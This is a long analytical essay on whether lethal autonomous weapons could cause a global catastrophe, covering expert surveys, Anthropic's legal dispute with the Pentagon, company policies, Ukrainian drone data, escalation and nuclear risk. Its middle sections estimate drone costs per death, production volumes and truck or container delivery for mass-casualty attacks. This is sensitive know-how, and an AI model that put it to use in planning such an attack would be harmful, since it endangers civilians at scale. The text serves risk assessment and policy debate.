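Some rankings are only implied. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at 1 in 10 over the next century, and gave no separate figure for autonomous weapons. Ord may have counted them under war or other risks, so the lack of a figure does not necessarily mean he considers them minor.

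In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant machines that turn evil, not weapons that armies use.

Paul Scharre, who has written on arms control for AI, did rate the risk as low, but only for the scenario in the film. In his December 2017 response, *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*, he argued that governments would develop defences and that terrorists were unlikely to get such drones in huge numbers. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn published a rebuttal a month later. Scharre's argument does not settle how dangerous the weapons would be in a war between armies.

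Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued for years that autonomous weapons might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, since they would not act out of fear or revenge and would not need to shoot first to protect themselves. In 2013 he nonetheless supported a moratorium until the machines could meet that standard. Even if he is right, armies that lose fewer soldiers by using robots might go to war more often.

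### What surveys have asked

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the most relevant survey. In autumn 2019, 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered it, about 17 percent of those invited. Each respondent saw two of three applications: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, and software for military logistics. The weapons question was whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on such weapons for that country's military. The survey defined these weapons as systems that can aim and fire "on their own" after a person activates them.

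Of the researchers asked about the weapons, 58 percent were strongly opposed, compared with 6 percent of those asked about logistics. This is good evidence that the researchers objected to the weapons in particular, not to all military work. But it does not show how dangerous they thought the weapons were, because someone might object on moral grounds to a weapon that kills few people. The answers also predate the drone war in Ukraine, which may have changed opinions.

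A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), did cover danger, but none of its 11 scenarios dealt with autonomous weapons. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how much concern each scenario deserved. False information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73 percent for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

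No large survey appears to have had AI researchers rank autonomous weapons directly against other AI risks, so there is no good basis for saying that most of them rank the weapons lower or higher.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired with the backing of about 30 countries, covers general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. Its chapters on risk deal with subjects such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. None is about autonomous weapons, because most of these use narrower software outside the report's scope. The omission is therefore not a judgement that they matter less.

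### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies have also had to decide which military uses are too risky. The most serious conflict is between Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

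In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive objected to mass surveillance on principle, because AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life (Amodei, 2026). His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more conditional. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to power them. He added that the safeguards such weapons need do not exist yet, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

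Anthropic accepted other uses of AI in war. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's military uses, and called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. The company's limit was close to the one in the Geneva draft, which also excludes decision-support software. The Pentagon's Maven system used Claude until officials replaced the model in 2026.

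The Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. It also did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic maintained that its limits covered broad areas of use and that it did not want to be involved in operational decisions.

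If Michael's account is right, his worry is reasonable, because an officer facing a missile attack cannot wait for a phone call. But a contract could exempt missile defence in advance, so the company would not have to drop the whole restriction.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel its cooperation. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

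The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was an unacceptable threat.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning in more detail.

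| Question | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What is a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
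| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it was unlawful | No, any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The different definitions explain much of the conflict. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied on what officials said at the time, including Hegseth's public attack on the company's "arrogance", while the appeals court accepted that the contract term was the real reason.

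The appeals court's majority also worried that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. That is a good reason to test every new version, which the Pentagon already does. Tests could miss a rare refusal in combat, but that is true of any company's model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

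Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon never considered the risks of the two uses Anthropic had refused, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

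The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No rehearing decision was known at the start of December 2026, and Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force despite its victory in San Francisco.

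Anthropic might not regain the military's business even if it wins in court. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Neither court decided whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

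### What other companies allow

Other companies have accepted broader military use, though some still have limits on paper.

| Company | Position on weapons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses fully autonomous weapons for now; allows most other military uses |
| OpenAI | Says its technology may not direct autonomous weapons; its contract allows "all lawful purposes" |
| Google | Had a ban on AI for weapons from 2018 to February 2025 |
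| xAI | Accepted the Pentagon's terms |
| Meta | Bans military use of its Llama models in general, but exempted American national security agencies in November 2024 |

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) called it stricter than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and named three "red lines", one of which forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract forbids independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive does not require human approval for every attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

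OpenAI believes the contract locks in the rules in force when it signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that it does not, based on the published wording and Supreme Court precedent. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business.

A technical limit may matter more. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the company provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", which would include a drone's own computer. A drone without a radio link cannot use a model in a data centre, so this limit keeps OpenAI's models out of the weapons most likely to need autonomy. It would not prevent a cloud model from coordinating drones that still have a link.

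Google has changed its position most. When it gave up its work on Maven in 2018, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the announcement. In it he argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, but he did not say that the weapons had become less dangerous. A company can abandon a limit because it fears rivals or wants contracts, so its policy is weak evidence of how its scientists rank the risk.

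Some employees still want limits. In February 2026 more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for restrictions on military use similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

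## Whether autonomous weapons alone could cause a global catastrophe

The main argument for ranking autonomous weapons below other AI risks is that the harm they can do is limited in scale. Someone has to build each weapon, bring it within range and give it a target, so killing more people takes more weapons. Several states already have nuclear weapons, which kill far more people at once. Anyone who expects a drone attack will also look for ways to stop it. If all three premises hold, autonomous weapons add little to the worst that could happen in a war.

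Researchers disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe global. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a book chapter on global risks from military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke use a low threshold of one million deaths within a few years, spread over several regions. A stricter threshold is 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people. Extinction is a much higher threshold, because a weapon would have to reach everyone to cause it directly. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, conclude that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival only indirectly, for example by setting off a larger war.

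### Drones do not copy themselves

Killing a million people with single-use drones takes at least a million drones if each kills no more than one person. A pathogen can spread after a single release without the attacker supplying anything more. If one person catches a virus and everyone infected passes it to two others, the 20th round of infections contains about a million people, though real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home.

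Maas and colleagues cite a 1969 UN study that compared the cost of causing the same civilian casualties with different weapons. The cost was $1 with biological weapons, $600 with chemical weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and about $2,000 with conventional ones. The figures are badly out of date, as Maas and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap between biological weapons and the rest is so large that the order probably still holds.

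Biological weapons can spread to the attacker's own side. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, expects major powers to rely on them less for this reason. A government keeps more control over drones, so it might use them where it would not dare to release a virus.

### One person and thousands of drones

Campaigners reply that the number of people an attack needs matters more than the number of weapons. An army with rifles can kill 100,000 people only if thousands of soldiers take part. Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons remove this limit because nobody has to supervise each one. A few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers", a phrase quoted in bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They therefore called them potential weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass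 destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many people without an army or a similar organisation.

In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered more than half a million people in about 100 days, largely with machetes, clubs and guns. The weapons were cheap, but the organisers had to persuade or force a great many people to use them. Autonomous weapons would let organisers carry out such killings with far fewer people.

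These drones could also select victims by face, uniform or religious dress. War on the Rocks quotes Tegmark's warning that a million killer drones from a single truck could kill "only a prescribed category of people" and leave everyone and everything else unharmed. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns that this could make ethnic cleansing and genocide easier. An attacker could also capture a city's factories and houses intact. Aguirre thinks the drones are more likely to be used than nuclear weapons because these features weaken both the moral and the practical reasons for restraint.

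The argument applies only to anti-personnel weapons, which attack people directly. Aguirre worries less about "force-on-force" weapons, which attack crewed vehicles and military installations. Their targets are more likely to be lawful, and they mostly kill members of the enemy's armed forces. He would keep most weapons in a third group legal. These attack other autonomous weapons, as a ship's missile defences do. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people therefore covers most of the danger of mass killing and would let armies keep their tank-hunting drones. An army could reprogram those drones to target people, but they are larger and more expensive than a drone built to kill one person, so it would have fewer of them.

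### What a million deaths would cost

Ukraine's drone war provides the best cost data. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said in March 2026 that killing one Russian soldier cost $878 in equipment (Mazurenko 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). In June he gave an average of $918 for the past year (RBC-Ukraine 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian*). Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* uses a round figure of $1,000.

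Other Ukrainian units have reported much higher costs. One brigade's chief of staff told Forbes that a kill cost up to $5,000, according to dev.ua. Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024) reports another commander's figures, which work out to about $20,000 per kill. Brovdi's figure covers equipment but not the pay and training of pilots. It may also count wounded soldiers as well as dead ones, since Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) reports a combined total. If it does, and 70 percent of the casualties died, the cost per death would be about $1,300.

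Aguirre's 2020 estimate is for a drone that does not exist yet. He assumed that small anti-personnel drones would cost $100 each in mass production, that half would kill someone, and that transport would double the cost. That comes to $400 per death. The table also includes the case where far fewer drones succeed.

| Assumption | Cost per death | One million deaths | 1% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
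| Figure reported for Ukraine | $1,000 | $1 billion | $80 billion |
| Aguirre's estimate | $400 | $400 million | $32 billion |
| Aguirre's drone, but only one in ten kills | $2,000 | $2 billion | $160 billion |
| Ukraine's figure, but only one in ten of the attacks that now succeed would do so | $10,000 | $10 billion | $800 billion |

A one-in-ten success rate is not especially pessimistic. Brovdi's forces flew 1.7 million sorties in a year and reported 102,000 Russians killed or wounded, or one for every 17 sorties. Many of those flights had other purposes, such as reconnaissance or attacking vehicles, so the success rate of drones aimed at people was higher.

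Many governments could afford to kill a million people under any of these assumptions. Turchin assumes that a superpower would pay at most about $100 billion for such a weapon, which would be enough to kill 1 percent of humanity in the first two rows but not in the others. The price may also fall. TechLetters' *Scaling to autonomous war drones* projects from the Ukrainian trend that it will reach $270 to $400 per soldier by 2030, but calls this an aggressive scenario because the enemy will adapt.

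However, money was never the main obstacle to mass killing. Kyle Bogosian, who defended autonomous weapons in a 2017 forum post, noted in the comments that a bullet already kills for about 25 cents. Another participant replied that the main cost of killing with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce. Both are right, and together their points imply that the price per death is a poor measure of the danger. The danger depends on whether a small group could get enough drones to enough victims before anyone stopped it.

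### Building enough drones

Maas and colleagues considered production a serious limit, citing a 2019 estimate that the whole world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. By 2025, Ukraine alone was making about 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that mass production was the remaining barrier to drones becoming a mass threat, and that barrier no longer exists for small piloted drones.

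At Aguirre's success rate of one death for every two drones, killing a million people would take two million drones, or less than half a year of Ukraine's output. If one drone in ten killed someone, it would take ten million drones, or a little over two years of output. At these rates, killing 1 percent of humanity would take 160 million to 800 million drones, or 36 to 178 years of Ukrainian production. A great power could build drones much faster, because the world makes more than a billion smartphones a year and a small drone needs many of the same parts. But it would have to convert a large industry to weapons production, and other governments would probably notice.

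Forecasts of drone production have also been much too high. Turchin, writing in 2018, used a projection that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021. Maas and colleagues put actual sales at around five million in 2020. These errors are weak evidence about how many drones a government would produce if it decided to build swarms, because its output would depend more on that decision than on any earlier trend.

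Even a very large stock of drones does not kill people in proportion to its size. Ukraine counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by its drones between January and late October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The figure comes from one side in the war and may be too high. If it is roughly right, Ukraine's drones kill well under a million people a year, even though the country has put much of its industry and many thousands of pilots into drone warfare. A surprise attack on a city could kill more people per drone, because civilians lack the trenches, nets and guns that soldiers have, but the drones would have to fly farther than most of Ukraine's do.

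### Getting them to their victims

Ukraine's small drones kill mostly near the front. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, describes a project to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep. The smaller, cheaper drones Aguirre envisions would have a shorter range. Turchin estimates that small battery-powered drones can fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, so someone has to bring them close to the victims.

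Aguirre suggests carrying the drones in a shipping container. Turchin estimates that such a drone might weigh 100 grams. At that weight, the 200,000 drones needed to kill 100,000 people would weigh 20 tonnes, which one container can carry. Tegmark's million drones would weigh 100 tonnes and need about four heavy trucks. If each drone weighed only 25 grams, one truck would be enough.

Range is a tighter limit than weight. Drones that fly two kilometres from a container can cover about 12.5 square kilometres. In a dense city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, 125,000 people live within range, so the drones would have to kill four out of every five to reach 100,000 deaths. If they killed one in ten, each container would cause 12,500 deaths. Killing a million people would then take 80 containers, each in a different place, and killing 1 percent of humanity would take 6,400. The attacker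 would have to open them at nearly the same time, before police and armies everywhere started searching.

Longer-range drones would need fewer launch sites but would cost more. Turchin suggests that tiny fuel engines could eventually carry small drones 1,000 kilometres, and that large drones could release smaller ones near the target. Armies already have aircraft that can do this, but air defences can detect large aircraft more easily than a truck in traffic. Commenters on *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, also considered missiles. A missile would have to slow down and release fragile drones in working order. A large state could develop such a missile, but a terrorist group could hardly test one in secret.

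Trucks are the most realistic option. Ukraine launched its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases from trucks it had sent deep into Russia. The operation used 117 drones and took a national intelligence service more than a year to prepare. A terrorist group would need to move perhaps a thousand times as many drones with far less help. It could bring them across a border in small batches, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion feared, but every extra shipment and helper gives the police another chance to discover the plot.

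The drones then have to find people. According to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, battlefield drones still need pilots because they have to avoid their own side's troops, see through camouflage and ignore decoys. The essay is right that a massacre requires less advanced software than a battle, because a drone allowed to kill anyone has far fewer distinctions to make. Such indiscriminate drones are cheap and nearly available, but they could not single out an ethnic group or spare children. The selective weapon that Tegmark describes needs better cameras and software in every drone.

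Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and the first explosions would send many others inside. A drone that runs out of power in ten minutes can't stay in the air until they come out. Turchin replies that few people can stay in a basement for more than a few days, and that drones could land and wait, break through weak walls together or recharge from sunlight. Each of these abilities would add weight and cost to a weapon that is supposed to cost $100.

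### Defence and retaliation

Defenders would also try to disable the drones or shoot them down. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that defenders could use jamming, high-powered microwaves, interceptor drones, nets and ordinary bullets, and that reflective tape can fool some recognition software.

Some of these defences work less well against autonomous drones. Such drones have no pilot's signal to jam, although they may still depend on satellite navigation, which defenders can disrupt. Attackers can also choose where to concentrate their drones, so defenders have to protect every place they might attack. Turchin therefore expects defence to lag behind attack and to cost more. Ukraine's and Russia's casualties partly support this view, since both armies have strong reasons to stop small drones and neither has managed to.

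The first city attacked might have no protection, and tens of thousands of people could die there even if other places had good defences. A global catastrophe would take many more attacks, and people would adapt between them. Governments could close borders to uninspected containers, put nets over busy streets and shut down the factories making the weapons. These measures would come too late if an attacker struck everywhere at once, but an attack of that size would need the largest and most visible preparations.

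Fear of retaliation might also deter an attack, since a state that killed 100,000 foreign civilians would risk invasion or a nuclear response. Retaliation deters terrorists less, but it deters the states that might supply or shelter them. Deterrence works only if the victims can tell who attacked, and Turchin warns that drones suit anonymous attacks and framing another country. A government could hide its role in a few launches more easily than it could hide the production of millions of drones.

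Some weak states might want swarms for this reason. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that such a state could threaten to answer any invasion with a mass drone attack, much as nuclear states threaten nuclear retaliation. The state would then have a reason to build the weapons without wanting to use them. But the stockpile would remain if the government fell, and someone could steal part of it.

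### States that already have worse weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and drone swarms would add little to the worst harm they could already do. Maas and colleagues quote estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. At Aguirre's price, killing 100,000 people with drones would cost $40 million, so a state that already has a nuclear programme would save nothing by switching. Maas and colleagues also quote Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most of today's nuclear weapons.

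The premise is much weaker for the other 180 or so states. Building a first bomb would take them years and billions of dollars, and they would need enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors watch closely. Drones require neither material. The comparison with nuclear weapons also covers only the maximum number of deaths. Governments have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and if they used swarms more readily, swarms could kill more people in practice despite a lower maximum.

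Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future unless political, economic or technological conditions change. They leave two exceptions open. Drones might carry chemical or biological agents, in which case the agent would determine the death toll, or a government might use them for mass repression or genocide at home. A government attacking its own population already controls the territory and the defences, so distance, borders and foreign retaliation offer much less protection. Such an attack is probably the most realistic way in which autonomous weapons alone could kill a million people, though deaths in a single country would not meet the chapter's requirement that a catastrophe affect several regions.

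Turchin considers the harder case of killing nearly everyone. He thinks drones could do this only if they become extremely cheap, perhaps under $1 each, defences lag behind, armies build swarms to kill civilians, and much more advanced AI arrives late. His guess is that the chance is roughly 1 percent. He thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that is also fought with nuclear and biological weapons.

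### "Slaughterbots" and the forecasts

The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* brought the idea of mass killing by drones to a wide audience. Its drones fit in a hand, recognise a face, fly to the person's head and set off a small explosive charge. Russell wrote a one-page outline for the film, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the production (Crowder (2017)).

Scharre, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), argued that the film depends on four assumptions: governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody can defend against them, governments cannot keep them from terrorists, and terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He called these "questionable, at best" and in some cases "completely fanciful". Russell and his colleagues answered that defence is harder than Scharre thought and that factories were already mass-producing small lethal drones such as the Switchblade.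 But the Switchblade weighs 2.7 kilograms and has a human operator, so it was weak evidence for swarms of palm-sized lethal drones that act autonomously.

Nine years later, both sides have been partly right. Governments do mass-produce small lethal drones, and many get through defences. But armies build them for the battlefield, people still pilot most of them, and no terrorist group is known to have carried out an attack like those in the film. In a later reply published by DSIAC, an American military research service, Scharre predicted, correctly so far, that armed groups would launch more, larger and more autonomous drone attacks, but not on a scale that would justify calling the drones weapons of mass destruction.

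According to Founders Pledge, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had considered whether anyone would assassinate a person with an autonomous weapon by 2025, and the question resolved "no". They now give a 75 percent chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That would be a serious crime wave or a large terrorist attack, but a million deaths would be 20,000 times as many as 50. Forecasters can therefore expect small attacks and still think a global catastrophe is very unlikely.

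### Whether autonomous weapons could save lives

Even if swarms never cause a catastrophe, autonomous weapons could raise or lower the death toll of ordinary wars. Ronald Arkin expects that they will eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit, adds that soldiers rarely make the moral judgement that critics want to preserve. In such a unit, observers, fire controllers and gun crews each carry out one step by fixed rules, and nobody weighs the attack as a whole.

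Bogosian also estimated the effect on total deaths. If soldiers make up half of the dead, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war. Total deaths would then rise only if wars became more than twice as common. In his model, this would happen only if governments thought that losing machines instead of soldiers saved them more than a third of the total cost of a war. He concluded that total deaths could rise or fall, with a better result in wars of national defence than in foreign interventions.

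If wars kill 100,000 people a year and autonomous weapons would spare a quarter of them, the weapons would save 750,000 lives over 30 years. A swarm attack that killed a million people would outweigh that benefit only if its chance of happening in those years was above 75 percent. If the weapons could start a nuclear war, a much smaller chance would be enough, because far more people would die.

But Bogosian's model assumes that machines replace soldiers and that each war kills as many civilians as before. An army might instead use drones alongside its infantry, and its soldiers would keep dying. A government that loses fewer soldiers may also fight for longer. Bogosian replies that remotely controlled machines would also reduce a government's losses, so a ban on autonomy alone would not remove the temptation to fight. That is a fair point about limits on autonomy, but it is not evidence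 that the machines save lives.

Scharre objects that obeying the law is not always enough. As an Army Ranger, he encountered a girl whom, in his view, the laws of war would have allowed his team to shoot as an enemy combatant, but none of them considered it. In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he said that a robot programmed only to follow those laws would have fired. Programmers could add a rule against shooting children, but they would have to think of every such case beforehand.

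Software can also protect civilians without choosing any targets. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. A piloted drone could carry the same software. This weakens Arkin's case for autonomy, because much of the gain he expects may come from better recognition, which would also be available if a person chose the target.

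The evidence from Ukraine is mostly about soldiers. Brovdi told The Economist that his forces kill 400 Russians for each person they lose, according to Mazurenko. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* cites commanders' estimates that up to 70 percent of Russian casualties now die. Russian military bloggers believe that soldiers survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes on some parts of the front (CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*). These figures come from people with a stake in the war, but they all suggest that drones protect the people who fly them and make the battlefield deadlier for everyone else.

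The danger to civilians depends largely on what the user wants. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, although their cameras showed them whom they were attacking. The same army would have chosen the programming of any autonomous weapon it used, which weakens the argument supporters of autonomy could make that a lawfully programmed machine would not have attacked them.

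Since people piloted nearly all of these drones, the war has tested cheap precision weapons much more than autonomous ones. No army has published a comparison of civilian deaths from autonomous and piloted weapons in similar attacks, so nobody yet knows whether Arkin is right.

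## Escalation, seizure of power and loss of control to AI

Autonomous weapons could contribute to a catastrophe even if they did not directly kill millions of people. They might draw countries into a larger war, help a few people take over a state, or strengthen an AI system that has escaped human control. A ranking based only on how many people the weapons could kill directly omits these dangers. But each danger also has causes that a limit on autonomous weapons would not remove.

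### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons would make wars more frequent even if they worked as promised. They assume, optimistically by their own account, that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and do not increase civilian deaths. Their argument has four steps:

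1. Machines replace soldiers at the front.
2. Fewer of the attacker's own people die.
3. The public objects less to the war.
4. Leaders start or join wars that they would otherwise have avoided.

If autonomous weapons replaced soldiers, a weak country could no longer deter an invader by threatening its troops, and might turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Equally matched rivals might accept small clashes between machines more readily, and any of these clashes could escalate. More capable weapons would make the problem worse because they would replace more soldiers.

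The fourth step is the hardest to test, though remotely piloted drones provide some evidence. Drones may make leaders more willing to launch missions, but losing one may also provoke less retaliation. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people in return for an aircraft with nobody on board. In wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players retaliated less when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. If incidents became three times as common but each was only a quarter as likely to escalate, the overall risk of a larger war would fall by a quarter, but nobody has good estimates of either number.

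As Bogosian noted, remotely controlled machines also keep soldiers out of danger, so a limit on autonomy would not interrupt this chain of events. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore propose that armies use autonomous weapons only in battles where their soldiers also fight. This would ensure that war still puts soldiers at risk, but few governments would endanger their soldiers for that purpose. Their proposals for public reports on deployments and independent observers in command centres are more realistic.

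### Exchanges too fast to stop

Suppose two rivals' armed drones patrol the same disputed waters with permission to return fire. One drone misclassifies a sharp turn as an attack and shoots. The other side's drones return fire within seconds, and others nearby join in. If the drones exchange fire every ten seconds and commanders need five minutes to understand the situation and order a halt, there will be 30 exchanges before the order is given. By then each government has suffered losses and may believe that the other started the fight.

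Something similar happened on the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 percent, most of it within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, but rival armies have no shared system that could pause both sides.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the pressure to escalate from the ability to manage it through diplomacy. Both were high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the paper's model, AI makes a great-power crisis more likely to become a war because events move faster than diplomats can respond.

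Drones run out of ammunition, however, and a clash at sea becomes a war only if leaders send more forces. Leaders who know that a machine may have made a mistake also have a reason to wait. This is reassuring for a fight between patrol drones, but less so if the first exchanges destroy radars or missile launchers, because a government that fears losing the rest may feel it has to strike at once.

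A limit on autonomous weapons would do more to prevent escalation than to stop war from becoming politically easier. A cap on the number of engagements would stop each drone from prolonging an exchange of fire, but the expert group dropped that provision in September 2026. Automatic missile defences, which would stay legal, are less worrying because they mostly shoot at incoming targets.

### How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

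Maas and colleagues think AI is considerably more likely to cause a global catastrophe through its effects on nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. They cite an estimate that a war with about 100 nuclear bombs could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by 20 to 40 percent for five years. As many as two billion people would be at risk of starvation, though some scientists dispute the climate models behind such figures.

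The first two columns of the table summarise the six routes to nuclear war that they describe. The last column shows how the draft rules apply to each route.

| Use of AI | How it could lead to nuclear war | Would a limit on autonomous weapons help? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated nuclear decisions | Software launches on a false alarm, or draws up a target list that nobody checks | Only if the launch system counts as an autonomous weapon |
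| Faster warfare | Leaders have less time, or rush because they overestimate an enemy's AI | Partly |
| Supporting systems | Faults spread from power grids or intelligence computers | No |
| Disinformation | False reports mislead leaders, perhaps because a third country planted them | No |
| Cyberattacks | An attack on shared military computers looks like an attack on nuclear command | No |
| Tracking nuclear forces | Drones that follow submarines make a first strike look feasible | Only if the drones are armed |

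The first route is the most direct, but few governments seem interested in automating launches, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to leave the decision to humans. The Soviet Union came closest with its Perimeter system. If operators switched it on in a crisis, and it then detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically, with only a few people still involved.

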